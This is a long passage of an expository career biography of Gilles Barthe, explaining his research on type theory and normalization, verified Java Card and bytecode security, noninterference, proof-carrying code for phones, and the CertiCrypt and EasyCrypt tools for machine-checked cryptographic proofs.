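# Gilles Barthe's career, from type theory to the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy

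## Education and early theorems about type systems, 1990 to 1999

Gilles Barthe is a computer scientist, a mathematician by training, who works on proving that software and cryptography are secure, with a computer checking each step of the proofs. He is a scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP) in Bochum, Germany, and a part-time research professor at the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid. In the 1990s he worked on something more remote from security, namely the logical languages in which people write machine-checkable proofs at all, and he changed university or institute every year or two while doing it. His posts:

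- 1990–1993: University of Manchester (doctorate in mathematics, 1993)
- 1993–1995: University of Nijmegen
- 1995–1997: CWI, the Dutch research centre for mathematics and computer science, Amsterdam
- 1997–1998: Chalmers University, Sweden
- 1998–1999: University of Minho, Portugal
- 1999–2008: INRIA Sophia Antipolis, France
- since 2008: IMDEA Software Institute, Madrid
- since 2019: MPI-SP, Bochum

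Barthe gives these dates on his own page, except the one for Bochum, which is the year the institute began. He also received a habilitation, a French qualification for directing research, from the University of Nice in 2004.

### Proofs a machine can check

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design has a stated property, usually with a computer checking the proof. It gives a stronger guarantee than testing because testing a sorting program on a million lists covers only those lists, whereas a proof covers every possible list. However, somebody has to write both the property and the proof in a formal language that leaves nothing for the reader to infer. People write these proofs in proof assistants, such as Coq (now called Rocq), Lean and Agda, which check every step.

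All three rest on type theory, a family of formal languages in which every expression has a type. In these languages, the expression λx.M stands for the function that takes an input x and returns M. Applying it to an input N means replacing x by N throughout M, and in the simplest of these languages this replacement is the only kind of computation step. Adding a type to x restricts what the function accepts. For example, λx:A.x takes an input of type A and returns it unchanged, so the function has type A→A.

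The arrow in a function type can also be read as "implies". In *A Notion of Classical Pure Type System*, Barthe, Hatcliff and Sørensen (1997) return to an old idea from constructive logic, that a proof of "P implies Q" is a construction that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The function λx:A.x does this for "A implies A", so it counts as a proof of that statement. Under this reading, types are statements, programs are proofs, and checking a proof means checking that a program has the corresponding type.

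To state anything interesting this way, types have to be able to mention values. "Array of length n" is such a dependent type, and it brings a complication that explains most of what Barthe worked on in this decade. Is an array of length 2+2 also an array of length 4? The checker has to run 2+2 to find out. If types can contain arbitrary programs, and some programs run for ever, then the checker can run for ever too. So logicians want a guarantee that computation in the language ends, a property they call normalization. (For the full theory there is a set of lecture notes from 2002, *An Introduction to Dependent Type Theory*, by Barthe and Thierry Coquand, a co-inventor of the calculus of constructions, the language from which Rocq's descends.)

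### The Manchester doctorate

Barthe's supervisor at Manchester was probably the logician Peter Aczel. An old version of Barthe's Wikipedia article names Aczel and gives the thesis title as "Term declaration logic and generalised composita", but the current version has neither. Aczel had already used that title for a conference paper about an abstract way of treating substitution (Aczel, 1991). Barthe may have reused his supervisor's title, or a Wikipedia editor may have mixed up two entries.

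Barthe and Aczel wrote a draft called "A notion of class for Type Theory", dated Manchester, August 16, 1993. The following June, Aczel gave a talk in Sweden about developing algebra inside type theory, which partly covered joint work with Barthe.

### A language from three lists

Barthe then went to Nijmegen, where Herman Geuvers finished a thesis in 1993 on pure type systems, the framework that Barthe would use for the rest of the decade. By then there were many typed languages, and theorists kept proving the same lemmas for each of them. Stefano Berardi and J. Terlouw had independently found pure type systems, a general scheme for such languages, in the late 1980s. All pure type systems have the same grammar and the same way of deriving types, and they differ only in three lists.

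The first list contains the sorts, which are the types of types. The axioms place one sort inside another. The rules determine which function types exist. Under a rule (s₁, s₂, s₃), if A belongs to s₁ and B belongs to s₂, the type of functions from A to B exists and belongs to s₃.

A standard example has two sorts, \* for ordinary types and □ for the level above, with the single axiom that \* belongs to □. There are four possible rules, written in the table as (s₁, s₂), which is short for (s₁, s₂, s₂).

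| Rule | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (\*, \*) | values that depend on values | λx:A.x |
| (□, \*) | values that depend on types (polymorphism) | one identity function that works for every type |
| (□, □) | types that depend on types | "list of …" |
| (\*, □) | types that depend on values | "array of length n" |

Every system in this group has the rule for ordinary functions, (\*, \*), and any combination of the other three rules. Henk Barendregt arranged the eight resulting systems as the corners of a cube. The system with all four rules is the calculus of constructions.

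Small changes to the lists can make a language inconsistent. Sokolov and Kuklev (2026) recount the classic case, System U, in *A sound pure type system with ranks as sorts and Type-in-Type*. System U starts from the corner of the cube that has everything except dependent types, adds a third sort above □, and allows functions from that new level into the two below. Jean-Yves Girard proved in 1972 that it contains a term whose computation never ends and whose type amounts to "every proposition is true". An early version of Per Martin-Löf's type theory had the same flaw because one of its sorts belonged to itself. Sokolov and Kuklev nevertheless built a system with a self-containing sort in which every computation ends, by giving each function type a higher rank than the type of its input.

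### Leaving out the domain

Barthe wrote *Domain-Free Pure Type Systems* (1997) while at CWI, with Morten Heine Sørensen of the University of Copenhagen. The paper gives every pure type system a second version in which functions are written without their domains, so that λx:A.x, where A is the domain, becomes λx.x. Haskell Curry had written his typed λ-calculus this way, but most later systems followed Alonzo Church, who included the domains.

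Deleting the tags from λx:A.x and λx:B.x leaves λx.x in both cases, so λx.x has both type A→A and type B→B. This happens even in the simplest system of the cube, where a tagged expression has only one type. The looser notation might also allow typings with no counterpart in the original system, and theorems about one version would then be of little use for the other.

The paper's main theorem settles that worry for systems that meet two conditions. Deleting all the tags from a correct typing always leaves a correct typing. Under the two conditions, the converse also holds, so every correct tagless typing can be obtained by deleting the tags from some correct tagged one. The first condition is that the system is functional, meaning that each sort belongs to at most one other sort by axiom and the rules assign at most one output sort to each pair of input sorts. The second is that the types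 of the tagged system normalize, meaning that for every type some order of computation steps reaches a final form, where no step remains.

The proof depends on normalization, which guarantees that types can be computed to a final form. The proof rebuilds a tagged typing from a tagless one piece by piece, and the tags on the rebuilt pieces may not obviously match. For example, a function may expect an input of type C while its input has type C′, where C and C′ are known only to agree once their tags are removed. Barthe and Sørensen compute both types to their final forms and show that two final forms that are the same without tags are also the same with them. C and C′ are therefore equal, and the function can be applied to the input.

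The tagless notation makes type checking harder, that is, deciding whether a given expression has a given type. A program can still do this for simply typed functions. The problem is undecidable for the system with ordinary functions and dependent types, so no program can answer every such question correctly. Barthe and Sørensen left the polymorphic case open, but noted that checking is decidable in any of these systems when everything in the question is already in final form. People working on ALF, a proof editor from Chalmers, held that this was enough in practice, since ALF lets its users introduce definitions.

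The tagless notation is harder to check, and its main use is in translations between systems. A continuation-passing translation rewrites a program so that each part takes an extra input, a function representing the rest of the computation. Compiler writers use such translations, and logicians use them to carry theorems from one system to another. In *CPS Translations and Applications*, Barthe, Hatcliff and Sørensen (1999) describe a problem that tags cause. The extra input needs its own tag, which depends on the type of the whole expression being translated. With dependent types, that type can contain further expressions that also need translating, so one has to define the translation and prove its properties at the same time. Removing the tags avoids this problem. They defined the translation for the tagless version of all eight systems in the cube, then used results relating the two notations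 to carry it back to the tagged versions.

The same three people also added classical logic to pure type systems. In constructive type theory, a proof that A cannot be false is not yet a proof of A, because it supplies no construction, though ordinary mathematics routinely accepts this step. In the late 1980s Timothy Griffin noticed that an existing programming instruction for jumping out of the middle of a computation could be given the type "not-not-A implies A", which is exactly the missing principle. Others added such instructions to particular typed languages. In the 1997 paper Barthe and his colleagues defined the addition for pure type systems in general, intending it for proof assistants in which classical proofs could still be run as programs.

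Their continuation-passing translation turns any contradiction in the classical system into one in the ordinary system underneath, so the classical system is consistent if the ordinary one is. Proving that every computation still ends was harder. The translation proved this for tagless systems but failed for many of the tagged ones, so for those they had to construct a mathematical model. The model covers a large class of systems, including a classical version of the calculus of constructions.

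### Ending one way and ending every way

Computation in these languages can often proceed in more than one order, so "it ends" can mean two things. A term is weakly normalizing if some order of steps ends, and strongly normalizing if every order does. The untyped term (λx.y)((λz.zz)(λz.zz)) is weakly but not strongly normalizing. Its outer part, λx.y, discards its input and returns y, so applying it first gives y in one step. Computing the input first never ends, because (λz.zz)(λz.zz) is a function applied to a copy of itself, and one step turns it into the same term again.

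The term has a normal form because reduction can discard the part that would reduce forever. In their 1999 paper, Barthe and colleagues give the intuition that, roughly, this is the only way a term can be weakly normalizing without being strongly normalizing.

An untyped term can be weakly normalizing without being strongly normalizing. The Barendregt–Geuvers–Klop conjecture is that if every typable term in a pure type system is weakly normalizing, then every typable term in that system is also strongly normalizing. In *Problem # 9* of a public list of open problems, Sørensen traces the written form of the conjecture to Geuvers's 1993 thesis. Barendregt presented it at a conference in Edinburgh in 1995.

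A proof that weak normalization implies strong normalization in pure type systems would save theorists a lot of work. Alan Turing proved weak normalization for the simply typed lambda calculus by choosing an order of reductions in which a measure decreases at every step. Proving strong normalization takes more complex methods, developed by William Tait and Jean-Yves Girard, which theorists have had to adapt to one calculus after another.

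Sørensen and Hongwei Xi found a way to derive the strong property from the weak one for some systems, by translating terms so that no function ever discards its input. In simplified form, the translation replaces λx.y with λx.kyx, where k is a new variable used only to keep x in the term. Applied to (λz.zz)(λz.zz), the new function gives ky((λz.zz)(λz.zz)), which still contains the endless part. If every typable term has some order of steps that ends, then so does the translation of any typable term M, because the translation is also typable. Since the translation discards nothing, all its orders end, by a known theorem of the λ-calculus. This implies that all orders end for M too.

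The difficulty is making the translation respect the types. Barthe, Hatcliff and Sørensen did this for a broad class of systems in 2001, proving the result stated in their paper's title, *Weak normalization implies strong normalization in a class of non-dependent pure type systems*. Mull's *An Irrelevancy-Eliminating Translation for Pure Type Systems* gives the exact class as the systems that are generalized non-dependent, clean and negatable.

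Mull shows that the generalized non-dependent systems are those that split into separate finite ladders of sorts. In a ladder, each sort belongs to the one above it, each function type has the same sort as its output type, and a rule (s, s′) may exist only if s′ is no higher than s. This allows polymorphism, where a value depends on a type, but excludes types that depend on values. "Clean" and "negatable" are further technical restrictions. Roughly, a system's negatability concerns whether it can form the "not A" types that the translation inserts.

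The result therefore does not cover the dependent half of the lambda cube, which includes the calculus of constructions. Separate proofs show that these systems are strongly normalizing, but no one has found a general argument.

Progress since 2001 has been slow. Mull extended the 2001 result to more systems by removing sorts and rules that cannot affect normalization and applying the result to what remains. These include some systems with dependent rules, though Mull calls the improvement "somewhat modest". In June 2025, Cody Roux's *Internal Proofs of Strong Normalization* still listed the conjecture as open. Roux plans to enlarge a type system so that, for each of its terms, the enlarged system contains a proof that the term is strongly normalizing. If the enlarged system is weakly normalizing, that proof has a final form, and Roux observes that final-form proofs of this kind are genuine.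 So far the construction works for simple types and polymorphic functions, which Roux conceded the 2001 paper had already covered.

### From the language to the program

These papers are about type systems rather than particular pieces of software. A normalization theorem covers every program that can be written in the language. That generality matters a great deal for a proof assistant such as Rocq, because if its language contained a term like the one in System U, every statement would have a proof and checking a proof in Rocq would establish nothing.

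The theorem guarantees that a program will end, but not that it will end soon, so it is less useful to programmers than it may seem. In Sokolov and Kuklev's system, deciding whether two terms compute to the same result can take time that grows like a tower of exponentials (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height grows with the input. The same is true for simply typed functions. Much software, such as an operating system, is also supposed to keep running rather than end.

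Sokolov and Kuklev's normalization proof began when a friend, Aleksandr Levin, half-jokingly put the question to GPT-6 Pro, which produced a proof in about twenty minutes. Because the proof was intricate and came from a language model, Sokolov and Kuklev rewrote it by hand in Rocq, which verified it with no extra axioms. Trusting the result therefore requires trusting Rocq but not the model.

*A Machine-checked Proof of Consistency for Impredicative Pure Type Systems* (Urciuoli, 2026) uses Agda to show that certain powerful pure type systems cannot prove a contradiction, but the proof assumes normalization. Normalization for systems as strong as the calculus of constructions does not seem provable in Agda. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of reasonable strength can prove its own consistency.

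The widest gap is between a formal statement and what somebody meant by it. If a type requires only that a function take a list of numbers and return a list of numbers, the checker accepts both a function that sorts its input and one that always returns the empty list. A dependent type can require the output to be in order, but the empty list still passes. To specify sorting, the type must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, and a person has to think of that. SiliconANGLE (2026) made the same point about a batch of Lean-checked proofs from an OpenAI model. Because Lean checks the proofs, nobody has to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement is the problem people had in mind.

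Normalization also has no bearing on whether a program keeps data secret. A program can have the right type, end on every input and return the right answer, and still reveal a password in what it prints. To rule that out, the types have to track who may see which data, a problem Barthe turned to after he joined INRIA in 1999.

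## INRIA Sophia Antipolis and proofs about information flow, 1999 to 2008

Barthe spent nine years at the Sophia Antipolis site of INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. He headed the Everest team, which worked on formal methods and security, according to a biography on the conference site of SIGPLAN, an association of programming-language researchers. His co-authors at the site included Guillaume Dufay, Bernard Serpette, Benjamin Grégoire, David Pichardie and Tamara Rezk. Rezk finished a doctorate at Nice in 2006 on confidentiality in downloaded code. In 2004 Barthe received a habilitation in computer science, which allowed him to supervise doctoral students.

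Much of the work was about Java on small devices, first smart cards and then phones.

### A smart card in Coq

Java Card is a cut-down version of Java for smart cards that hold several applications. It appealed to banks and card makers because developers already knew Java and an issuer could in principle load new applications onto a card after handing it out. Loading new applications also makes the cards hard to secure, because a payment program may share a chip with another company's loyalty scheme, and a firewall in the platform has to keep each away from the other's data. By 2001 researchers had found several problems in this security model, most notably in how applications share objects.

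Java Card was also small enough to model completely or almost completely. For example, it had no multi-threading and did not load new classes while a program was running. A compiler turns a Java Card program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that a program called a virtual machine carries out. In *A Formal Executable Semantics of the JavaCard Platform* (2001), Barthe, Dufay and colleagues described this machine in Coq. They defined each instruction as a function that takes the machine's state and returns the next state. The state consists of the objects in memory, the static fields of classes, and a stack with an entry for each method in progress.

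The model covered every Java Card instruction and the firewall. The model and its proofs came to 15,000 lines of Coq. The model was also executable, so the team could run real Java Card programs on it and compare the results with those of the reference implementation from Sun, the company behind Java.

They could not define a complete run inside Coq, however, because Coq accepts only functions that always end, and a Java program may run forever. So they defined a single step in Coq, extracted it as a CAML program, and put a loop around it.

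The main proof was about the bytecode verifier, which inspects a program before it runs and rejects it if, for example, it would treat a number as a memory address. Barthe and his colleagues built their verifier from a second, simpler machine that computes with types instead of values. They proved that the simpler machine correctly imitates the full one, that the verifier always finishes, and that a program which passes never causes certain errors in the full machine, such as taking a value from an empty stack. The proof assumed some basic facts about memory management. The verifier did not check that programs initialise their objects properly, and it restricted subroutines, which are stretches of bytecode that several parts of a method can share. A later toolset, *JaKarTa System*, was meant to derive such verifiers from the Coq model more automatically.

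### Types that guarantee an end

Coq's termination requirement caused trouble elsewhere too. Its basic rule allows a function to call itself only on a piece of its original input. The team gave every class in the Java Card model a full list of its ancestors to avoid defining functions that climb from class to class.

Quicksort sorts a list of numbers by removing the first one, filtering the rest into a list of smaller numbers and a list of larger ones, and sorting both lists in the same way. It always ends, because both lists are shorter than the original. But the filter builds new lists, which are not pieces of the old one, so the basic rule is too strict to allow the definition.

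Barthe continued to work on type theory at INRIA, and one of his main subjects was type-based termination, which puts the missing information into the types. The type of a list includes a bound on its length, and filtering takes a list of length at most n to another list of length at most n. To check a recursive definition, one assumes that the function works on lists of length at most n and checks that its body then works on lists of length at most n+1. Quicksort passes this check because removing the first number from a list of length at most n+1 leaves a list of length at most n, and filtering cannot make that list longer.

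No such check can accept every function that ends, since Turing showed that termination is undecidable, so some definitions will always need a separate argument from the user. IRISA's *Publications of year 2006* lists a tool that Barthe wrote with Julien Forest, David Pichardie and Vlad Rusu for defining recursive functions in Coq and reasoning about them.

### Two runs in one

Noninterference keeps data secret, which bytecode verification and a guarantee of termination do not. It means that secret inputs cannot affect what an observer sees. Suppose a program has a secret variable h and a public variable l. If two runs start with the same value of l and both end, they must end with the same value of l, even if h starts with different values.

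The usual way to enforce this was a type system that labels every variable as secret or public. It forbids copying a secret into a public variable or assigning to a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. A computer can check these rules automatically, but they reject many secure programs. If l is public and h is secret, the assignment l := h − h always puts 0 in l, yet a simple type system rejects it because h appears on the right.

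In *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (2004), Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk turned to general methods for proving properties of programs. Those methods deal with one run at a time, while noninterference compares two. So they wrote the program out twice, one copy after the other, and renamed every variable in the second copy. Since the copies share no variables, one run of the doubled program amounts to two independent runs of the original. Noninterference then becomes an ordinary claim about a single run: if l = l′ at the start, then l = l′ at the end.

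Take the program "if h is positive then l := 1 else l := 0". Doubled, it reads:

> if h > 0 then l := 1 else l := 0;
> if h′ > 0 then l′ := 1 else l′ := 0

If it starts with h = 1, h′ = 0 and l = l′, the first line sets l to 1 and the second sets l′ to 0. The public results differ, so the program leaks, although it never copies h into l. Anyone who reads l learns whether h is positive.

If both zeros in the assignments are changed to ones, the program becomes secure, and the doubled version makes that easy to prove. Each of h and h′ is either positive or not, which gives four cases, and l and l′ end up as 1 in all of them. The type system would still reject the program because it assigns to l inside a branch on h.

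Such proofs can use Hoare logic, a standard system for proving claims of the form "if A holds before the program runs, B holds afterwards". Every secure program then has a proof, provided that one can prove the facts about numbers and other data that the proof relies on. But a person or a tool has to find the proof, which can be much harder than running a type checker.

Darvas, Hähnle and Sands had already used self-composition in a different logic in 2003, as Barthe and colleagues acknowledged in their conference talk. The 2004 paper applied it more widely, including to programs that make random-looking choices and programs with pointers. Doubling a large program gives an automatic tool much more to process. Yang, Vizel and colleagues later reduced this work in *Lazy Self-composition for Security Verification* by duplicating parts of the program only when necessary.

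### Code that travels with its proof

In September 2005 Barthe became scientific coordinator of MOBIUS, a four-year European project on securing Java programs for mobile phones. It had 16 sites in ten countries, according to the Mobius Consortium. INRIA led it, and the partners included ETH Zürich, Edinburgh and Chalmers as well as companies such as SAP and France Télécom.

Some 1.2 billion handsets could run the kind of Java program the project dealt with. Their main defence was to ask the user before a program did anything risky, such as opening a network connection. In *MOBIUS*, a report on the project's first year, Barthe, Beringer and colleagues pointed out that users approve these requests one at a time without knowing what will come next, and that with enough customers somebody will accept even a plainly malicious one. A phone operator could sign a program to reduce the number of requests,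 but had little evidence for deciding whether to do so. Software companies kept their source code private, and a single application might exist in hundreds of versions for different handsets.

MOBIUS proposed to supply the evidence through proof-carrying code, an approach that George Necula, Peter Lee and others developed in the 1990s. In its basic form it works like this:

1. The device has a security policy, for example that no program may send the address book over the network.
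2. The supplier proves that the program obeys the policy, and ships the code together with a certificate, which is a condensed form of the proof.
3. The device checks that the certificate proves the policy for exactly this code.
4. If the check succeeds, the device runs the program. Otherwise it refuses.

The supplier has to find the proof, which usually takes far more work than checking it. The device does not have to trust the supplier or the network. If somebody tampers with the code on the way, the device rejects the program unless the certificate still fits, in which case the altered program also obeys the policy. A digital signature, by contrast, shows who signed the code, not how it behaves.

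The project worked on three kinds of certificate:

| Certificate | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in a program logic | can express almost any policy | finding the proof takes human help |
| Type derivation | a computer can generate it | may reject good programs; each property needs its own type system |
| Result of an analysis that tracks approximate values | a computer can generate it | each property needs its own approximation |

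Another problem was that people mostly verify source code, but phones receive bytecode. In *MOBIUS*, an article announcing the project, Barthe (2005) therefore proposed compilers that would translate the proof along with the program.

The phones of the time lacked the computing power for the full proof checking that the third step of the scheme required. In the project's main scenario, the operator checks the certificate and signs the program, and the phone checks only the signature. This fits poorly with Barthe's stated aim of "dispensing with centralized trust entities", because the phone's owner still has to trust the operator. The operator does benefit, because it can check a stranger's program automatically and with far less work than verifying it from scratch. The project also explored lighter certificates, based on types, that a phone could check itself.

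### A machine-checked verifier for bytecode

One result of this work was a checker for noninterference in Java bytecode. In *A Certified Lightweight Non-interference Java Bytecode Verifier* (2007), Barthe, Pichardie and Rezk proved in about 20,000 lines of Coq that every program the checker accepts is noninterfering, under an assumption about one part of the checker. It handles objects, arrays, method calls and exceptions, which earlier type systems for bytecode had typically left out.

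Bytecode has jumps where source code has if-then-else blocks, so the checker must first work out which instructions each branch controls. If the branch depends on a secret, the checker forbids those instructions from changing public data. Exceptions make this harder because they create branches that don't appear in the source. Suppose a method receives a secret object y and sets one of its fields to 3. If y is null (there is no object), Java throws an exception. An observer who sees the method return normally therefore learns that y was not null, so the checker has to treat the normal return itself as secret.

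A person would easily miss a case in this kind of proof. In the team's model, a method call can proceed in five ways, so comparing two runs gives fifteen possible pairs, and each needed its own proof.

The assumption is that a preliminary analysis, which rules out exceptions that can never happen, is correct. Barthe and his colleagues had verified the other two parts of the checker but not this one. The theorem also covers only single-threaded programs and runs that end. A program that loops forever when h is positive and otherwise stops satisfies the definition, even though an observer who waits long enough can guess the sign of h. The proof also assumes that a reference to an object reveals nothing except the object's contents, but Daniel Hedin and David Sands had shown in 2006 that most implementations of Java's libraries break this assumption.

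In his 2008 slides *Language-based methods for software security*, Barthe reduced what a user must trust to Coq and the formal definition of noninterference. For an actual phone, the user must also trust that Bicolano, the Coq model of the Java virtual machine that the theorem is about, is accurate. According to the first-year MOBIUS report, nobody can formally prove such a model correct. One can only test it, so the project built an executable version of parts of Bicolano to compare it with other implementations. The proof also doesn't cover anything the model omits. Bicolano has no clock, for instance, so the theorem does not exclude timing leaks, which Barthe worked on later.

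### Releasing a secret on purpose

Noninterference also forbids things that people want programs to do. A PIN check, for example, is useful only if it reveals whether a guess matches the secret PIN. The same guess can get different answers with different PINs, so the check violates noninterference. Even a wrong guess reveals something, since it eliminates one of the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs.

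The first-year MOBIUS report stated that type systems for information flow had "not found substantial applications in practice", and gave the rigidity of noninterference as one reason. Barthe, Pichardie and Rezk wanted to try their verifier on existing programs written in Jif, a version of Java that tracks information flow. But most of those programs deliberately release secrets, which the verifier could not allow.

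The reply is controlled release, or declassification, in which the policy specifies what a program may reveal. Self-composition handles this easily. For the PIN check, Barthe and colleagues compared only pairs of runs in which the guess is right both times or wrong both times. The program gives the same answer in both runs of each pair, so it passes. If it also printed the first digit of the PIN, two runs with wrong guesses and different PINs could print different digits, so it would fail.

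But the policy covers only one guess. An attacker who can try all 10,000 PINs will find the right one without violating the policy, so something else has to limit the number of attempts. More generally, a person has to decide what to release, and a proof cannot show that the decision was wise. In *Report on safe information release*, Askarov, Barthe and colleagues called declassification essential for practical use and saw the challenge as telling intended releases from unintended leaks.

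Encryption is a harder case than the PIN. An encrypted message depends on the secret text inside it, so strict noninterference forbids sending it over a public network. A policy can permit the release, but only by assuming that the encryption hides the text. Proving this requires reasoning about random keys and how much computing an attacker can do.

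## IMDEA in Madrid and machine-checked cryptographic proofs, from 2008

Barthe moved to the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid in April 2008 and continued a project on encryption there. The project had begun in June 2006, while he was at INRIA, according to *Formal Certification of Game-Based Cryptographic Proofs* (Zanella Béguelin, 2010), a doctoral thesis that Barthe supervised. The project aimed to have a computer check the kind of security proof that cryptographers publish. It produced two tools, CertiCrypt in 2009 and EasyCrypt in 2011. Barthe stayed on part-time in Madrid after he became a director in Bochum, according to the IMDEA Software Institute's *Gilles Barthe* page.

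Barthe built CertiCrypt with Santiago Zanella Béguelin and Benjamin Grégoire. Grégoire stayed at INRIA and worked on both CertiCrypt and EasyCrypt from there. Zanella Béguelin was a researcher at IMDEA by 2011 and then went to Microsoft Research. Pierre-Yves Strub joined IMDEA in 2013 and is one of EasyCrypt's main authors, according to the IMDEA Software Institute's *Pierre-Yves Strub* page. François Dupressoir came as a postdoctoral researcher after a doctorate on proving C programs secure, and has concentrated on EasyCrypt's libraries of cryptographic definitions and reusable proof steps. Strub and Dupressoir both helped write the tool's tutorial, *EasyCrypt* (2014).

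Justin Hsu, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, spent two summers in Madrid and worked on the connection between EasyCrypt's logic and an old technique from probability theory. In *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning*, Hsu (2017) calls Barthe "a third, unofficial adviser". Marco Gaboardi, then at the University at Buffalo, worked with Barthe and Hsu on proofs about differential privacy.

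### How handwritten security proofs go wrong

A security proof in cryptography usually shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a problem experts believe is hard, such as inverting RSA, rather than showing outright that nobody can break the scheme. The proof has to cover every strategy an attacker might use and all the random choices on both sides, and few people read such proofs closely.

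The cryptographer Shai Halevi remarked in 2005 that "We generate more proofs than we carefully verify", and added that some published proofs were wrong as a result. Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues quoted his remark in the slides for their 2011 talk *Computer-aided security proofs for the working cryptographer*. Two other cryptographers, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, thought many proofs in the field had become "essentially unverifiable".

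In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way of scrambling a message with random bits before encrypting it with a function such as RSA, along with a proof of its security. Several industry standards later recommended it. The proof was supposed to cover attackers who can get other ciphertexts decrypted even after seeing the one they want to break. In 2001 Victor Shoup discovered that it covered only attackers who make all their decryption requests before seeing that ciphertext. Eiichiro Fujisaki and colleagues repaired the proof for RSA, showing that OAEP with RSA was secure after all, though with a weaker numerical guarantee.

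In *Beyond Provable Security*, Barthe, Grégoire, Yassine Lakhnech and Zanella Béguelin produced a machine-checked version of the repaired proofs, correcting what they called "minor glitches" in the published versions.

### A proof by a sequence of games

CertiCrypt and EasyCrypt both follow a style of proof that cryptographers already used on paper. A game, in this style, is a short program in which an attacker plays against a challenger. The basic game for public-key encryption has four steps:

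1. The challenger generates a public key and a secret key, and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker picks two messages.
3. The challenger tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

A blind guess is right half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's advantage, the difference between its chance of winning and 1/2. A scheme that uses no randomness fails because the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext it was given.

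The person writing the proof starts with this game and changes the program a little at a time, until the attacker plainly has no better than an even chance. They must bound how much each change can alter the attacker's chance of winning. The bounds add up to a limit on the advantage in the original game.

Zanella Béguelin introduces CertiCrypt with a short example, ElGamal encryption, which works with powers of a fixed element g in a finite group. The secret key is a random number x and the public key is gˣ. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random y and sends gʸ together with gˣʸ·m. The receiver uses x to compute gˣʸ from gʸ, then divides it out to recover m. The proof relies on the decision Diffie–Hellman assumption, which states that no efficient program given gˣ and gʸ can distinguish gˣʸ from gᶻ, where z is a fresh random number.

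The proof makes two changes:

- Replace gˣʸ·m with gᶻ·m. Suppose this lowered the attacker's chance of winning from 60% to 50%. One could then build a program B that distinguishes gˣʸ from gᶻ. B takes whichever value it receives, plays the challenger with it, and answers "gˣʸ" if the attacker wins. It would give that answer 60% of the time for gˣʸ and 50% of the time for gᶻ, which the assumption rules out if B is efficient.
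- Replace gᶻ·m with gᶻ. This changes nothing the attacker can observe, because multiplying a fixed element of the group by a uniformly random one gives a uniformly random one.

After both changes, the ciphertext no longer depends on the message, so the attacker wins exactly half the time. Its advantage in the original game therefore equals B's advantage in distinguishing the two values, and B runs for about as long as the attacker.

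Other proofs need another kind of step, where two games behave identically unless some unlikely event happens. In the OAEP proof, that event is the attacker asking for the hash of the random seed hidden inside the ciphertext. The attacker could guess the seed by luck, with probability at most q/2^ρ for q queries and a seed of ρ bits. With 2⁶⁰ queries and a 160-bit seed, that is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The attacker could also work out the seed, but would then have recovered enough to invert the underlying function, which the proof assumes is hard. Zanella Béguelin's machine-checked bound for OAEP, against attackers who cannot get anything decrypted, is the sum of these two probabilities.

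### Pairing random choices

To check such steps by computer, Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella Béguelin needed a logic for comparing two programs that make random choices. They extended a logic that Nick Benton had published in 2004 for programs without randomness, and called the result probabilistic relational Hoare logic, or pRHL. Where self-composition runs two copies of a program one after the other, pRHL steps through two programs side by side. Its judgements have the form

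> c₁ ~ c₂ : Φ ⇒ Ψ

Here c₁ and c₂ are programs, Φ is a relation between their memories at the start, and Ψ is a relation between their memories at the end. If neither program makes random choices, the judgement means that whenever Φ holds at the start and both programs end, Ψ holds at the end. With random choices, each program has many possible outcomes, each with its own probability. The judgement then means that whenever Φ holds at the start, the outcomes of c₁ can be paired with those of c₂ so that Ψ holds for every pair. Each pair also has a probability, and the probabilities of the pairs that include a given outcome of either program must add up to that outcome's probability.

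The rule for random sampling is where the pairing comes from. Suppose c₁ picks x₁ uniformly from a finite set A, and c₂ picks x₂ uniformly from a set B of the same size. Choose any function f that matches each element of A with a different element of B. If Φ guarantees that Ψ will hold whenever x₁ = v and x₂ = f(v), for every v in A, then

> x₁ := random(A) ~ x₂ := random(B) : Φ ⇒ Ψ

The person writing the proof is free to choose f, and a good choice can make the rest of the proof trivial.

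The one-time pad shows this well. It encrypts a message by combining it with a random key of the same length using ⊕, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they agree. Take the messages 101 and 011, which differ by 110. Let c₁ encrypt 101 and c₂ encrypt 011, each with its own random three-bit key. Now pair each key k in c₁ with the key k⊕110 in c₂. If k is 001, its partner is 111, and both programs output 100:

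> 101 ⊕ 001 = 100
> 011 ⊕ 111 = 100

The same happens for every other key, because 011 ⊕ (k ⊕ 110) is always 101 ⊕ k. So Ψ can be "the two ciphertexts are equal".

This proves secrecy because the pairing uses each of the eight equally likely keys exactly once on each side. For every key that turns 101 into a given ciphertext, exactly one key turns 011 into the same ciphertext. Each ciphertext is therefore just as likely under either message, so an attacker who sees it learns nothing about which one the sender chose. The pairing exists only in the proof, and a real attacker sees only one ciphertext. The proof also covers only one use of the key. If somebody encrypts two messages with the same key, combining the ciphertexts with ⊕ cancels the key and reveals where the messages differ.

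Because a pRHL proof can choose how to pair the random outcomes of two programs, two correct judgements cannot always be combined. If two programs each toss a fair coin, one can prove that the coins agree, by pairing heads with heads, and also that they disagree, by pairing heads with tails. Both judgements are correct, since either pairing reproduces two fair coins, but no single pairing makes the coins both agree and disagree. Zanella Béguelin points out that the obvious rule for combining two conclusions is therefore unsound in pRHL.

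### CertiCrypt and EasyCrypt

Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin presented CertiCrypt in *Formal Certification of Code-Based Cryptographic Proofs* (2009). With Sylvain Heraud, they presented EasyCrypt in *Computer-Aided Security Proofs for the Working Cryptographer* (2011).

| | CertiCrypt | EasyCrypt in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes | the games, and a Coq proof script for each step | the games, with hints |
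| The computer supplies | routine changes to the code; a check that B is efficient | most of the reasoning between games, using automated solvers |
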